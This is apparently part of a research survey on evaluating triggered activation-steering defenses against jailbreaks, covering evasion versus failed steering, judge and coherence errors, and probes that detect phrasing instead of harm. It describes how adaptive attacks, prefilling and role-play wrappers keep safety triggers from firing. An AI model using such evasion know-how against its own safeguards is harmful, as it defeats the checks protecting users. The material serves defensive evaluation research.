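Bosco and Srinivasan also tested an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the trigger, on Falcon-Mamba-7B. The trigger fired on all the harmful prompts before the attack and on none afterward. Attack success rose from 6.7% to 95.0%, the same rate as with no defense. The trigger also fired on none of the wrapped prompts for RWKV-6, but there the share of harmful answers was 19%, because the undefended models differ in how readily they answer.

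### Splitting the attack success rate

For a trigger that decides once, on the prompt, every harmful request falls into one of two groups. If the trigger is silent, the user gets exactly the unsteered model's reply. If it fires, the user gets the steered model's reply. The attack success rate is therefore a sum:

attack success = P(silent and unsteered model complies) + P(fires and steered model complies)

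Here "complies" means the model gives a useful harmful answer. The first term is the evasion rate and the second is the rate of failed steering.

Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests, and the trigger does not fire on 40 of them. The unsteered model answers 25 of those and refuses the other 15. The trigger fires on the remaining 160, but the steered model still answers 8. The evasion rate is 25/200 = 12.5%, the steering failure rate is 8/200 = 4%, and the attack success rate is their sum, 16.5%. Perfect steering would reduce attack success only to 12.5%. A trigger that fired on all 200 requests would reduce it to about 5%, if steering still failed on one request in twenty.

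The sum also bounds evasion for CAST on Hermes 2 Pro, where Lee and colleagues' trigger missed at least 66 of 450 harmful prompts. The model with CAST failed to refuse 75 of the 450, so between 66 and 75 prompts (14.7% to 16.7%) did not activate the trigger and were not refused. The evasion rate could be lower, because a reply that isn't a refusal is not always useful.

Under the formula, attack success equals the undefended rate if the trigger never fires. On the wrapped prompts for RWKV-6, for example, the replies with and without the defense were byte-identical. If the trigger fires on every harmful prompt, attack success equals the rate under always-on steering, which can be worse than no defense. On Mistral-7B under role-play, Bosco and Srinivasan's trigger fired on every harmful prompt, so there was no evasion, but steering raised attack success from 63.5% to 78.0%.

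With detect-then-refuse, the second term is zero, because a fixed refusal message never complies. All remaining attack success is then evasion.

#### Why the two rates can't be multiplied

Papers often report both the trigger's miss rate and the undefended attack success rate, but multiplying them gives the evasion rate only if a miss and a successful attack are independent events. In the example with 200 requests, the miss rate is 20%. If the unsteered model answers 50 of the 200 requests, its attack success rate is 25%, and the product is 5%. The actual evasion rate is 12.5%, because the model answers the requests that the trigger misses far more often than the rest.

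In published tests, the relation between evading detection and succeeding as an attack varies widely. Biswas found that injections the detectors missed worked about as often as those they caught, so evasion and success were close to independent. *AgentShield* (2026) describes a system that uses decoy tools, among other checks, to detect when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. It raised an alarm on only 25.8% to 36.5% of attack attempts, but on 90.7% to 100% of the attacks that succeeded against commercial models. The models refused most attacks, and AgentShield can detect only attacks that the agent acts on, so its miss rate on all attempts would make it look like a poor detector.

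An activation trigger that scores the prompt lacks this advantage because it must decide before the model responds. It could even err in the opposite direction. If one change to the prompt both keeps the trigger from firing and removes the model's own refusal, the prompts that the trigger misses are the ones the model is most willing to answer. Evasion is then more common than the product of the two failure rates implies.

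Measuring the evasion rate therefore requires the trigger's decision and the unsteered model's reply for each prompt, because a test of the complete defense records only whether the attack got through. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) addresses the same problem in a defense for agents that operate a computer by running each attack twice, once with the full defense and once with one component switched off. If attack success does not change, that component cannot be credited with stopping the attack, because another check or the model's own refusal may have done so. With the relevant component off, every attack succeeded in four groups of tests, and 55% to 80% succeeded in the others, where another check still blocked some of them.

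#### Graded triggers

The formula requires a trigger that either fires or doesn't, which graded methods such as DSAS and AdaSteer don't have. In these methods, a low score weakens the steering, so evading the trigger is the same event as weak steering. A tester can still compare the steered reply with the unsteered one, but attributing a failure to the trigger or to the steering would be arbitrary.

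The definition also changes if the trigger checks the answer as well as the prompt. An evasion then has to keep the trigger from firing until the model has written the useful part of the answer.

### Mitra's claim about harmless references

In June 2026, Subhadip Mitra argued in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* that a large class of conditional defenses has an unavoidable gap. Under what Mitra calls a corollary, any defense is "blind" to attacks whose activations lie inside a harmless reference if it decides whether to intervene by measuring how closely the activation at a single layer matches that reference.

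The reference can take several forms, including a cone or a subspace. A cosine threshold defines a cone, the set of all activations within a certain angle of a harmless direction. AlphaSteer's null-space method uses a subspace, which contains only the activations that can be built from a limited set of directions. Mitra applies the corollary to AlphaSteer, CAST and steering triggered by a probe on the prompt.

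#### The premises

Let h(x) be the activation that input x produces at the chosen layer, and let R be the harmless region. Suppose the defense depends only on h(x) and never steers when h(x) is in R. If an attacker has an input x* for which h(x*) is in R, the defense does not steer on x*, and the model processes x* as if it were undefended.

The conclusion is hard to dispute because it adds almost nothing to the premises. A metal detector can't detect weapons that contain no metal, but that doesn't tell us whether anyone can make such a weapon or whether it would work. Mitra's argument likewise assumes that x* is in the region where the trigger doesn't fire, then concludes that the trigger doesn't fire on x*.

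The same reasoning applies to defenses outside the class that Mitra describes. A linear probe has no harmless reference, but it still does not fire on inputs whose activations fall on one side of its decision boundary. A trigger that reads ten layers likewise does not fire on some combinations of ten activations. The only exception is a trigger that fires on every input, which amounts to always-on steering. The corollary therefore gives no reason to prefer one trigger over another. Triggers differ in how hard it is to write a harmful prompt that does not fire them and that the model still answers.

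#### Whether such inputs exist

An attacker controls text, and some activations cannot be produced by any text. The corollary does not show that any harmful prompt produces an activation in R, or that the model would still understand such a prompt well enough to answer it usefully. Evasion requires both, so the corollary alone does not establish that any evasion exists.

The shape of the reference matters a lot. Suppose activations have three entries, and later layers use the third to determine the content of a harmful request. A harmless prompt has the activation (3, 1, 0), and the trigger does not fire when an activation's cosine similarity to the direction (1, 0, 0) is at least 0.5.

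| Prompt | Activation | Cosine similarity | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (3, 1, 0) | 0.95 | Silent |
| Plain harmful | (1, 1, 4) | 0.24 | Fires |
| Disguised harmful | (3, 1, 4) | 0.59 | Silent |

The disguised prompt lies inside the cone with its harmful content intact, because the cone restricts only the angle to one direction. A null-space defense would steer the same prompt strongly if every harmless prompt has a zero in the third entry, since the steering matrix could then respond to the disguised prompt's value of 4 there. To escape, the attacker would have to reduce that entry to zero, which in this toy model also removes what the later layers need to answer. Mitra's corollary covers both defenses equally, but the null-space defense is much harder to evade.

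An attacker has more ways to evade the trigger in a real model, because the trigger may read only the last token of the prompt while later layers can still use the harmful request through attention to earlier tokens. Mitra's main example, prefilling, relies on this. The attacker writes the opening of the model's reply, and Mitra argues that the activation at the end of the input then resembles that of a model complying with a harmless request, even though the harmful instruction is still present earlier in the text.

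This is a plausible way for both conditions to hold together, but it is no longer supported by evidence. The November 2026 version of the paper has a notice that errors in the evaluation code leave the original version's results unsupported. As the notice correctly states, the corollary is unaffected. It never depended on data, but the claim that prefilled prompts actually lie inside the reference did.

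Mitra also gives a different explanation for Mistral-7B, that the defense applies a correction in the wrong direction on inputs unlike those used to build it. If that is right, this is a failure of steering and does not support a claim that the trigger failed to fire.

#### Evidence from other work

Bosco and Srinivasan's adaptive attack shows that harmful prompts can avoid setting off a trigger that reads one layer and still get useful answers. However, their trigger was a linear probe, and the attacked prompts scored below its threshold but still well above ordinary harmless prompts. Because the attacked prompts did not enter the region that harmless prompts occupy, they are not an example of what Mitra describes.

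Sheng and colleagues give an example that comes closer. In their plot, the activation of a jailbreak prompt made with the published method ReNeLLM lies at the edge between the harmless and malicious groups. The undefended model answered the prompt. With AlphaSteer, the activation moved away from the harmless group and the model refused. The prompt was near the harmless region but evidently outside the part of it where AlphaSteer does nothing. The plot also compresses thousands of dimensions into a few, so groups that touch in it may be far apart in the full space.

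*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) makes the stronger claim that under adaptive attacks, the activations of jailbreaks and harmless prompts at a single layer become effectively inseparable. If so, inputs of the kind Mitra describes should be easy to find. But the paper proposes a detector that follows a prompt through all the layers, so emphasizing the weakness of single-layer methods helps its case. Inseparable activations would also only keep the trigger from firing, and the model would still have to answer.

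A trigger is harder to evade when it checks activations in more than one place. The detector in *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) measures how closely activations align with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, then compares the whole pattern with those of harmless and plainly harmful prompts. It can still detect a jailbreak that matches the harmless prompts at one layer if the jailbreak differs from them at another.

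Mitra extends the corollary to triggers that check every token as the model writes. The logic carries over, but the premise is much more demanding because the activation must stay inside the harmless region at every token checked, including those of the harmful answer. The tokens of a reply to a harmful prompt tend to score as harmful even when the reply is a refusal. An attacker would have to prevent this for the length of a useful answer, and the corollary gives no reason to think that is possible.

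## Telling a missed trigger from failed steering

Attack success rate counts both evaded triggers and failed steering, so you can't tell from a high rate which part of a conditional defense went wrong. A high rate may not even mean the model gave harmful answers, because steering can garble its text and a judge can score the garbled text as compliance. A better trigger won't fix a faulty steering vector, and improving either one won't fix a judge that miscounts. Bosco and Srinivasan use several kinds of steering with the same trigger, which makes it possible to separate these faults.

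### A 100% attack success rate without evasion

A baseline modeled on CAST had the worst scores in their comparison. With this defense, Falcon-Mamba-7B had an attack success rate of 100.0% under prefix injection, persona role-play and fictional framing. Without any defense, the rate was between 81.5% and 98.0%, so the baseline seems to have made each attack more successful.

However, only 57 of the 600 replies passed the coherence test (10.5% under prefix injection, 7.0% under role-play and 11.0% under fictional framing). In a separate run, 99.5% of the unsteered model's replies to prefix injection were coherent. When the trigger doesn't fire, the user gets the unsteered reply, so an incoherent reply is strong evidence that the trigger fired. By that reasoning, it fired on at least 89% of the prefix-injection prompts.

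Comparing the baseline with the main defense gives a tighter bound. Both use the same probe and threshold, so they miss the same prompts. The main defense had an attack success rate of 5.0% under prefix injection, so missed triggers can account for at most 5 percentage points of the baseline's 100% rate. At least 95 points must therefore come from prompts where the trigger fired but steering failed.

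The main defense and the baseline use different steering vectors. For the main defense, Bosco and Srinivasan took the difference of means from the update that each layer adds to the residual stream. For the baseline, they took it from the residual stream itself, which already contains the output of all earlier layers. They then ran a control with the same trigger and size of push, changing only the source of the vector and where they added it.

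| Vector estimated from | Vector added to | Attack success, Falcon-Mamba-7B | Attack success, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer update | Layer update | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| Layer update | Residual stream | 6.0% | 23.0% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100.0% | 48.0% |

On Falcon-Mamba, the results depended only on the source, not the place. The Mistral-7B results show the same pattern less clearly, and the gap between 15.0% and 23.0% is within the margin of error for 100 prompts. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network did not remove the contrast between the main defense (6.7%) and the baseline (100.0%).

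The baseline's strength was also a poor choice. At α = 2 instead of 4, its attack success under prefix injection was 41.0%, still far above 5.0%. Bosco and Srinivasan give no coherence figure for α = 2, so some of the 41.0% may be broken text too.

These results don't measure CAST as Lee and colleagues designed it. The baseline replaces CAST's cosine trigger with a probe and reuses the steering layers selected for the main defense, whereas Lee and colleagues chose the layers and strength by hand for each model. The 100.0% applies to one steering vector at one strength and is not an estimate of how often a jailbreak evades CAST's own trigger.

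### How gibberish becomes a successful attack

The judge in these tests, Llama-Guard-3-8B, labels each reply safe or unsafe and has no category for nonsense. In one run at α = 6, no reply passed the coherence test, yet the judge labeled 48.5% of the replies to prefix injection and 60.5% of the replies to role-play harmful.

Fluent replies can mislead a judge too. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three models with 50 harmful requests. One method translates each request into four languages with little training data, and a request counts as a success if any of the four replies passes the judge. Under keyword matching, which passes any reply that contains no phrase from a list of refusals, this method succeeded on 96.0% of requests, pooled over the three models. It succeeded on 2.7% when a language model judged the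 replies using the rubric of StrongREJECT, a benchmark that grades how useful an answer is. The researchers read the final replies from one of the models, Vicuna-7B, and found that 31 of 50 had merely translated the request back into English.

The rubric rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) a reply is, each from 1 to 5, and combines the ratings as

score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply counts as a success if it scores above 0.5. A back-translation that rates 1 on both scales scores 0 although it refuses nothing, and a reply rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625 and counts.

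The lowest figure isn't necessarily the right one. A third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, found no successes for a fictional-framing attack that the rubric scored at 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels to settle which was wrong. Bosco and Srinivasan found similar disagreement, with all four of their judges agreeing on only 72.8% of prompts. Llama-Guard put the undefended success rate of prefix injection at 98.0%, while ShieldGemma-9B, a safety classifier from a different model family, put it at 78.0%. With the defense on, these rates fell to 5.0% and 2.0%. The proportional drop is similar under either judge, but comparing one judge's undefended rate with the other's defended rate would be meaningless.

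Studies differ in how they treat broken text. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a study of steering refusal, removes replies that are very short, repeat one token many times in a row or have a very low probability under the unsteered model. This removed about 24% of the data at one layer. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) instead reports replies that are both harmful and coherent as a share of all 313 test prompts. In one of its tests, every reply was coherent at a strength of 1, but only 63 were at a strength of 3 and 4 at a strength of 5. Discarding the broken replies would have left almost nothing to measure at a strength of 5.

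The CAST-style baseline makes the difference plain. Under prefix injection, the judge called all 200 replies harmful, and 21 of them were coherent.

| Way of counting | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore coherence | 200 of 200 | 100.0% |
| Discard broken replies | 21 of 21 | 100.0% |
| Require harmful and coherent, out of all prompts | 21 of 200 | 10.5% |

Discarding the gibberish changes nothing here, because the few remaining replies are the ones that steering affected least. Only the third count measures how many people would have received a readable harmful answer. By that count, the baseline also looks like a decent defense, since the undefended rate was 98.0%, but it would presumably give harmless users repetitive nonsense too whenever the trigger fired by mistake.

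Even the third count depends on the coherence test. Bosco and Srinivasan used two tests, one for repeated tokens and one for repeated word pairs, which gave the same result on 88.1% of 750 replies. They differed mostly on very short replies and on replies that loop through the same phrase, which the token test misses. Neither test would reject a fluent back-translation, so a coherence test cannot replace a judge that checks whether the reply answers the request.

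### Replacing the steering with a fixed refusal

Detect-then-refuse is a useful control because it keeps the trigger but replaces steering with a fixed refusal message, which removes any chance of failed steering. If steering adds protection of its own, it should do better than the fixed message.

Steering and the fixed refusal message tied on attack success. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard was 46.3% with steering and 47.5% with the fixed message. The small gap comes from the 21% of harmless prompts that set off the trigger. The fixed message refuses all of them, while the steered model refused 94%, so steering let through roughly one more harmless prompt in a hundred.

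Bosco and Srinivasan detected refusals in this comparison by phrase matching, the weak kind of judge described above. They rescored 50 of the steered replies with Llama-Guard and again found no successful attacks. At higher strengths, however, phrase matching classified broken text as neither refusal nor help. Measured attack success rose and measured over-refusal fell, although the model was not complying with any requests. The over-refusal figure alone would have made this damage look like an improvement.

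They accept the tie and do not present the steering as a better defense. They want to know where a model represents refusal, and they use steering to test this.

The tie might not survive repeated requests. All these tests used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so asking again produces the same reply. Deployed models usually sample. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2-7B the same 50 plain requests with no jailbreak, and none succeeded in a single attempt. With 100 sampled replies per request, the rubric found at least one success for half of the requests. If each reply has an independent probability p of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful reply in K attempts is

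1 − (1 − p)^K

which turns a 1% risk per reply into about 60% over 90 replies. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the formula is only a guide.

A trigger that scores only the prompt gives the same result every time that prompt is sent. If it fires on a prompt sent 100 times, detect-then-refuse would return its fixed message every time, while a steered model could comply on any of the 100 attempts. This is a reason to prefer the fixed message, but a test that samples one reply per prompt cannot detect it. Nobody appears to have measured this difference for a triggered defense.

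### Steering fades in longer answers

The defense on Falcon-Mamba got much worse when replies were 256 tokens long instead of 64. Bosco and Srinivasan reported both coherence and attack success, so we can see how it got worse.

| Replies of 256 tokens | No defense | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection, attack success | 98.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 17.5% | 48.5% |
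| Prefix injection, coherent replies | 99.5% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Role-play, attack success | 82.5% | 89.5% | 91.5% | 55.0% | 60.5% |
| Role-play, coherent replies | 100.0% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% |

The rise in success rate at α = 4 under prefix injection, from 5.0% to 17.5%, comes from the steered replies, not from the trigger. The trigger fired on the same prompts at both lengths, and the undefended success rates barely changed, so any prompt it missed would have contributed about as much as before.

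Weak steering left the text intact but didn't stop the attacks. Under role-play, the attack success rate was 91.5%, compared with 82.5% with no defense, and almost all the replies were coherent. Strong steering lowered the success rate mainly by making the text incoherent. Bosco and Srinivasan also report that once replies ran past 64 tokens, the model went back to giving a disclaimer and then complying.

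We can't tell from the table how many replies at α = 4 were both harmful and coherent. Under prefix injection, 17.5% of replies counted as harmful and 10.5% were coherent, but the coherent replies may all have been harmful, or none of them may have been. The share that were both could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 10.5%, and under role-play anywhere from 0% to 23.5%. Either way, a defender who expects answers longer than a few sentences would do better with detect-then-refuse.

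### Attacks tuned against the steering

The results so far come from ready-made jailbreaks. Bosco and Srinivasan also ran an adaptive attack that took the steering into account, and this time the trigger was the weak point.

On Mistral-7B, the researchers first tuned attacks against the undefended model and ran them against the triggered defense. The trigger fired on all 100 prompts. They then tuned a second set of attacks against the model with always-on steering, so that the search could adapt to the refusal vector, the layers where it was applied and its strength. They ran this second set against the undefended model, the always-on version and the triggered defense.

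| Defense on Mistral-7B | First attack: Llama-Guard | First attack: ShieldGemma | Second attack: Llama-Guard | Second attack: ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 16.0% | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Triggered steering | 18.0% | 5.0% | 44.0% | 12.0% |
| Always-on steering | not reported | not reported | not reported | 5.0% |

The second attack was tuned against always-on steering but succeeded only 5.0% of the time against it, the same rate as the first attack achieved against the triggered defense. The second attack did much better against the triggered defense. Across three runs with 300 prompts in total, ShieldGemma rated the first attack successful against the triggered defense 3.7% of the time and the second 15.3%. It rated the second attack successful against always-on steering 2.3% of the time.

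The paper's list of limitations describes the rise from 3.7% to 15.3% as the result of an attack on the complete triggered system. But according to the appendix that reports the experiment, the attack was tuned against always-on steering and then transferred to the triggered system. The search therefore did not reward lowering the trigger score, which fell as a by-product of working against the steering.

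Always-on steering allows a rough measure of the damage. Where a trigger fires, triggered and always-on steering produce the same reply, so those prompts cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other:

triggered − always-on = P(silent and unsteered model complies) − P(silent and steered model complies)

The first term on the right is the evasion rate, and the second cannot be negative, so the difference is a lower bound on the evasion rate. In the earlier example of 200 requests, the evasion rate was 12.5%. If always-on steering had let through 2 of the 40 requests that the trigger missed, the difference would be 11.5 percentage points.

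For Mistral-7B the difference is 15.3 − 2.3 = 13.0 points, but it has to be interpreted more loosely. Bosco and Srinivasan explain that the second attack lowered the trigger's scores at individual layers, so the defense steered at fewer of them. A prompt could then avoid the trigger at some layers but not others. The 13 points therefore reflect missed steering at some or all layers, and the paper doesn't report how many prompts escaped steering altogether.

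The size of the effect also depends on the judge. Under Llama-Guard, the triggered defense gave no protection from the second attack, with a rate of 44.0% with the defense and 42.0% without it. Bosco and Srinivasan discount this result because an agreeable opening can sway Llama-Guard even if the rest of the reply refuses. They rely instead on ShieldGemma, which they say reads the whole response. But in their human check on other replies, ShieldGemma was the strictest of the four judges and missed 10 answers that both raters considered harmful, so its 15.3% could be too low. Under both judges, the second attack did more damage than the first, but neither judge has been checked against human raters on these Mistral replies.

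#### The same kind of attack on Falcon-Mamba

The defense worked much better on Falcon-Mamba. Bosco and Srinivasan again had the steering active while they tuned the attack, this time with 100 prompts. The trigger fired on all 100, and the attack success rate was 1.0%, compared with 15.0% for the undefended model. They conclude that Falcon-Mamba's trigger is the more robust of the two.

That conclusion is probably too generous. The attack was weak, so even a trigger that never fired would have let through only about 15 harmful answers. A much stronger tuned attack, which succeeded 97.5% of the time on the undefended model, got a harmful answer 6.5% of the time against the defense, but it was not adapted to the steering or the trigger. An attack aimed at the trigger score itself kept a Falcon-Mamba trigger from firing on any prompt. The 1.0% result is good evidence that the steering holds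 up and that its trigger does not fail by accident, but poor evidence about an attacker who deliberately tries to keep the trigger from firing.

### What a test should report

Few published tests allow the comparisons above. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* ran always-on, CAST-style and probe-triggered steering on the same attacks, which is the right design, but the errors in its evaluation code leave nothing to compare. A test that could tell the three faults apart would report at least these quantities, on the same prompts and with the same judge:

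| Quantity | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| How often the trigger fires under each attack, and at how many layers if each layer decides separately | A silent trigger looks like weak steering |
| Attack success with no defense | A weak attack makes the defense look strong, as 15.0% may have done on Falcon-Mamba |
| Attack success with always-on steering | Failed steering looks like evasion, as on long replies |
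| Share of all replies that are both harmful and coherent | Broken text counts as compliance, as in the CAST-style baseline |
| Length of the replies and number of replies per request | Steering that fails late or occasionally passes the test |
| False-alarm rate and over-refusal | A defense that refuses everything looks safe |

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) already makes part of this distinction. It has separate columns for refusals, replies that bypass the model's safety training, and degenerate text, so a reader can see whether refusals fell because the model complied or because its output became degenerate.

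If the trigger decides only once, based on the prompt, the simplest way to get most of these figures is to record three things for each harmful prompt: whether the trigger fired, the model's reply without steering, and its reply with steering always on. The triggered defense would give one of these two replies, so it doesn't need a separate run. The tester can also change the threshold later and recompute every rate without generating new text.

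## Whether the trigger reads the request or its wrapping

A trigger can miss a harmful request even when nobody designed the request to evade it. It learns whatever separates the harmful training examples from the harmless ones, whether or not that is related to harm. If the harmful examples are all commands and the harmless ones are all questions, phrasing separates them as well as content does.

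Suppose an activation has two entries, one for harmful content and one for phrasing. The harmful training prompts are at (2, 3) and the harmless ones at (0, 0). A trigger built from the difference of means scores a prompt (x, y) as 2x + 3y, which gives 13 for the harmful prompts and 0 for the harmless ones, so 6.5 is a natural threshold. Because the score includes phrasing, the trigger misses a harmful request in unfamiliar phrasing at (2, 0), which scores 4, and fires on a harmless request phrased like the harmful examples at (0, 3), which scores 9.

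Training on all four combinations removes the weight on phrasing. The harmful prompts now average (2, 1.5) and the harmless ones average (0, 1.5), so their difference is (2, 0).

### Harmless prompts in a jailbreak template

Bosco and Srinivasan looked for this fault in each of their models. They trained one probe only on plain prompts, including harmful ones and harmless ones that sound dangerous. They trained another on the same prompts plus copies of both kinds placed inside jailbreak templates. Then they measured how often each probe fired on new harmless prompts in a template.

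| Where the probe reads | Fires on wrapped harmless prompts, plain training | Fires on wrapped harmless prompts, wrapped examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 78% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0% |
| RWKV-6 | 0% | 0% |
| Zamba2-7B, attention output | 100% | 0% |
| Zamba2-7B, Mamba output | 100% | 100% |

On Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probe trained on plain prompts fired on every harmless prompt in a template. Retraining the probe with wrapped examples cut this to 0%, and it still fired on 100% of the harmful prompts in a template.

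The probe trained on plain prompts had no templates in its training data, so it can't have learned to recognize one. More likely, the template text happened to shift activations toward the harmful side, and the probe had no training examples from which to learn to ignore that shift. It flagged every wrapped harmful prompt, but this is little evidence that it detected the harmful requests, since it would have fired on anything in the same template.

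Attack success doesn't show whether a probe responds to the request or its wrapping, because the original and retrained probes both fire on every wrapped harmful prompt. Retraining the probe changed attack success under prefix injection from 15% to 14% on Mistral-7B and from 1% to 0% on Llama-3.1-8B. Only a test with wrapped harmless prompts can distinguish the two probes. In use, the difference would affect people who paste a role-play template into an ordinary request.

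Retraining failed at one site, the output of Zamba2's Mamba layers, where the retrained probe still fired on all the wrapped harmless prompts. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that no linear probe there can separate a wrapped harmless prompt from a harmful one, whatever its training data. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one kind of retraining, but the result does leave them without a usable trigger at that site.

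The same site strongly affects refusal, so a site that works well for steering can still be a poor place for the trigger. When Bosco and Srinivasan took a refusal direction from Llama, mapped it into Zamba2 and removed it at the Mamba output, the share of plain harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 8.9% to 93.3%.

### A wrapper that keeps the trigger from firing

RWKV-6 had the best result in that screen. Its plain-trained probe fired on every harmful prompt, wrapped or not, and on no wrapped harmless ones. Yet, as described earlier, RWKV-6's trigger missed every harmful prompt in a published role-play wrapper, which lowered the average score from 1.000 to 0.011. The two results presumably come from different templates. If so, a probe that handles one template well may still miss every harmful prompt in another.

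Bosco and Srinivasan then tested whether the failure was specific to that probe. They trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B and transferred it to RWKV-6. They ran the same prompts through both models, fitted the rotation that best aligns Llama's activations with RWKV-6's, and applied it to the probe. The transferred probe gave the plain harmful prompts an average score of 0.994 and the wrapped ones 0.000.

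They take this as evidence that the wrapper changes the representation rather than just evading one classifier. In the toy example, the wrapper would move a harmful prompt's first entry from 2 toward 0, so any probe relying on that entry would miss the prompt.

The second probe is less independent than it looks, though. The same kind of rotation, applied to Llama's refusal direction, recovers RWKV-6's own refusal direction almost exactly (cosine similarity 1.00). The carried-over probe may therefore read nearly the same direction as the original, in which case both would miss the same prompts. The experiment rules out a quirk in how the RWKV-6 probe was fitted, but the harm could still be readable along some other direction. Training a probe on harmful and harmless prompts inside that wrapper would test this.

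RWKV-6 gave harmful answers to few of the wrapped prompts even without steering. If most of its other replies were refusals, some sign of harm must have remained somewhere in the model despite the wrapper.

A new threshold or a few more examples may be enough to fix a badly placed boundary. But if the wrapper has moved a harmful request's activations onto the harmless ones along every direction at that layer, the trigger has to read from somewhere else in the model.

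### New datasets and new phrasings

Jailbreak templates change a request's wording drastically, but Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed in *False Sense of Security* that much smaller changes are enough to make classifiers miss harmful requests. They trained classifiers on the last-layer activations of seven models, using one harmful and one harmless dataset for each classifier. The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on unseen prompts from the same datasets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of plain harmful requests they had not trained on.

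The classifiers did worst when trained on ForbiddenQuestions, catching at most 15% of the new harmful requests, though these misses are not necessarily evasions. A likely reason is that the harmful examples in ForbiddenQuestions are questions, while the harmless examples came from Alpaca, which consists largely of commands. AdvBench also consists of commands, so a classifier that had learned phrasing would classify its requests as harmless.

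Wang and colleagues tested the phrasing explanation by having a language model replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When the harmless versions were then rephrased without changing their meaning, the classifiers flagged at most 17%. But when asked directly whether a prompt was safe, three of the models themselves answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in four datasets.

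One harmful dataset and one harmless one make a very narrow training set, and more variety helps. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary requests. For each dataset, Fomin trained probes on the other 17 and tested them on that one.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when the test dataset was new. The probe therefore misranked about 4 in 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts on familiar datasets and about 88 in 1,000 on new ones.

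Part of the problem is that a probe can learn which dataset a prompt came from. Eleven of Fomin's datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so knowing the dataset was enough to know the label, and a classifier trained on the activations identified the right dataset 89% of the time. Fomin tried several standard corrections, including reweighting the examples and projecting out the directions that identify a dataset, but none closed the gap.

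*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured the same effect by having probes score two collections of harmless prompts. An early-layer probe separated the two collections with an AUC of 0.866, but it separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of only 0.643 and blocked 21 of 100 plain harmful prompts. A middle-layer probe detected harm much better, with an AUC of 0.933 and 89 of 100 harmful prompts blocked, though it also separated the two harmless collections with an AUC of 0.792.

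### Whether activations add anything to the words

If a probe mostly detects wording, a classifier given only the text should do as well. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) made this comparison on 15 models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They rewrote harmful and harmless requests with new wording, persuasive framing and jailbreak-style wrappers, then scored the rewrites with Latent Guard, a published monitor that, like FGAS, compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts.

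A classifier based on word frequencies ranked the rewrites better than Latent Guard did on every model when both used the request up to its last word. Trained probes did better than Latent Guard, but only about as well as a classifier built on sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning produced by a separate small model. Activations were more useful at the last token before the reply, where detectors caught 44% of the harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. The detectors missed the rest even though nobody had optimized the rewrites against a probe.

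*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found a clearer advantage for activations over text. On XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts share the same alarming words, probes on four models reached AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.728. Tsatsos always tested on prompt types that the probe had not trained on. The advantage shrank on OR-Bench, whose prompts come from a different source and where the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes also fired on 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful.

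A threshold carried over from one prompt set to the other did even worse. When chosen to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, it caught 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench. The same probes still worked well when Tsatsos applied them unchanged to later models built from the same base, with the AUC on XSTest changing by between −0.011 and +0.027. Changes in how users write may therefore weaken the defense more than model updates do.

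### Better examples and better questions

Results conflict on how well a probe can detect harm once wording no longer helps. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) pairs each harmful request with a harmless one of similar form on the same topic. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports that AUC in that study fell from at least 0.996 on unmatched prompts to between 0.590 and 0.690 on the pairs. Bosco and Srinivasan, however, reached 0.99 on Falcon-Mamba with pairs matched for template and length, where a classifier limited to surface features got 0.54.

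The training data probably accounts for much of the gap. *The Entanglement Wall* fitted its probe to AdvBench requests and Alpaca instructions, which differ in far more than harm, while Bosco and Srinivasan trained on matched pairs. The activations seem to contain the information, but a probe is unlikely to learn to use it if easier cues are available in training. Matched pairs don't fully solve the problem. When Bosco and Srinivasan left one whole category of XSTest out of training, the AUC on that category fell as low as 0.78.

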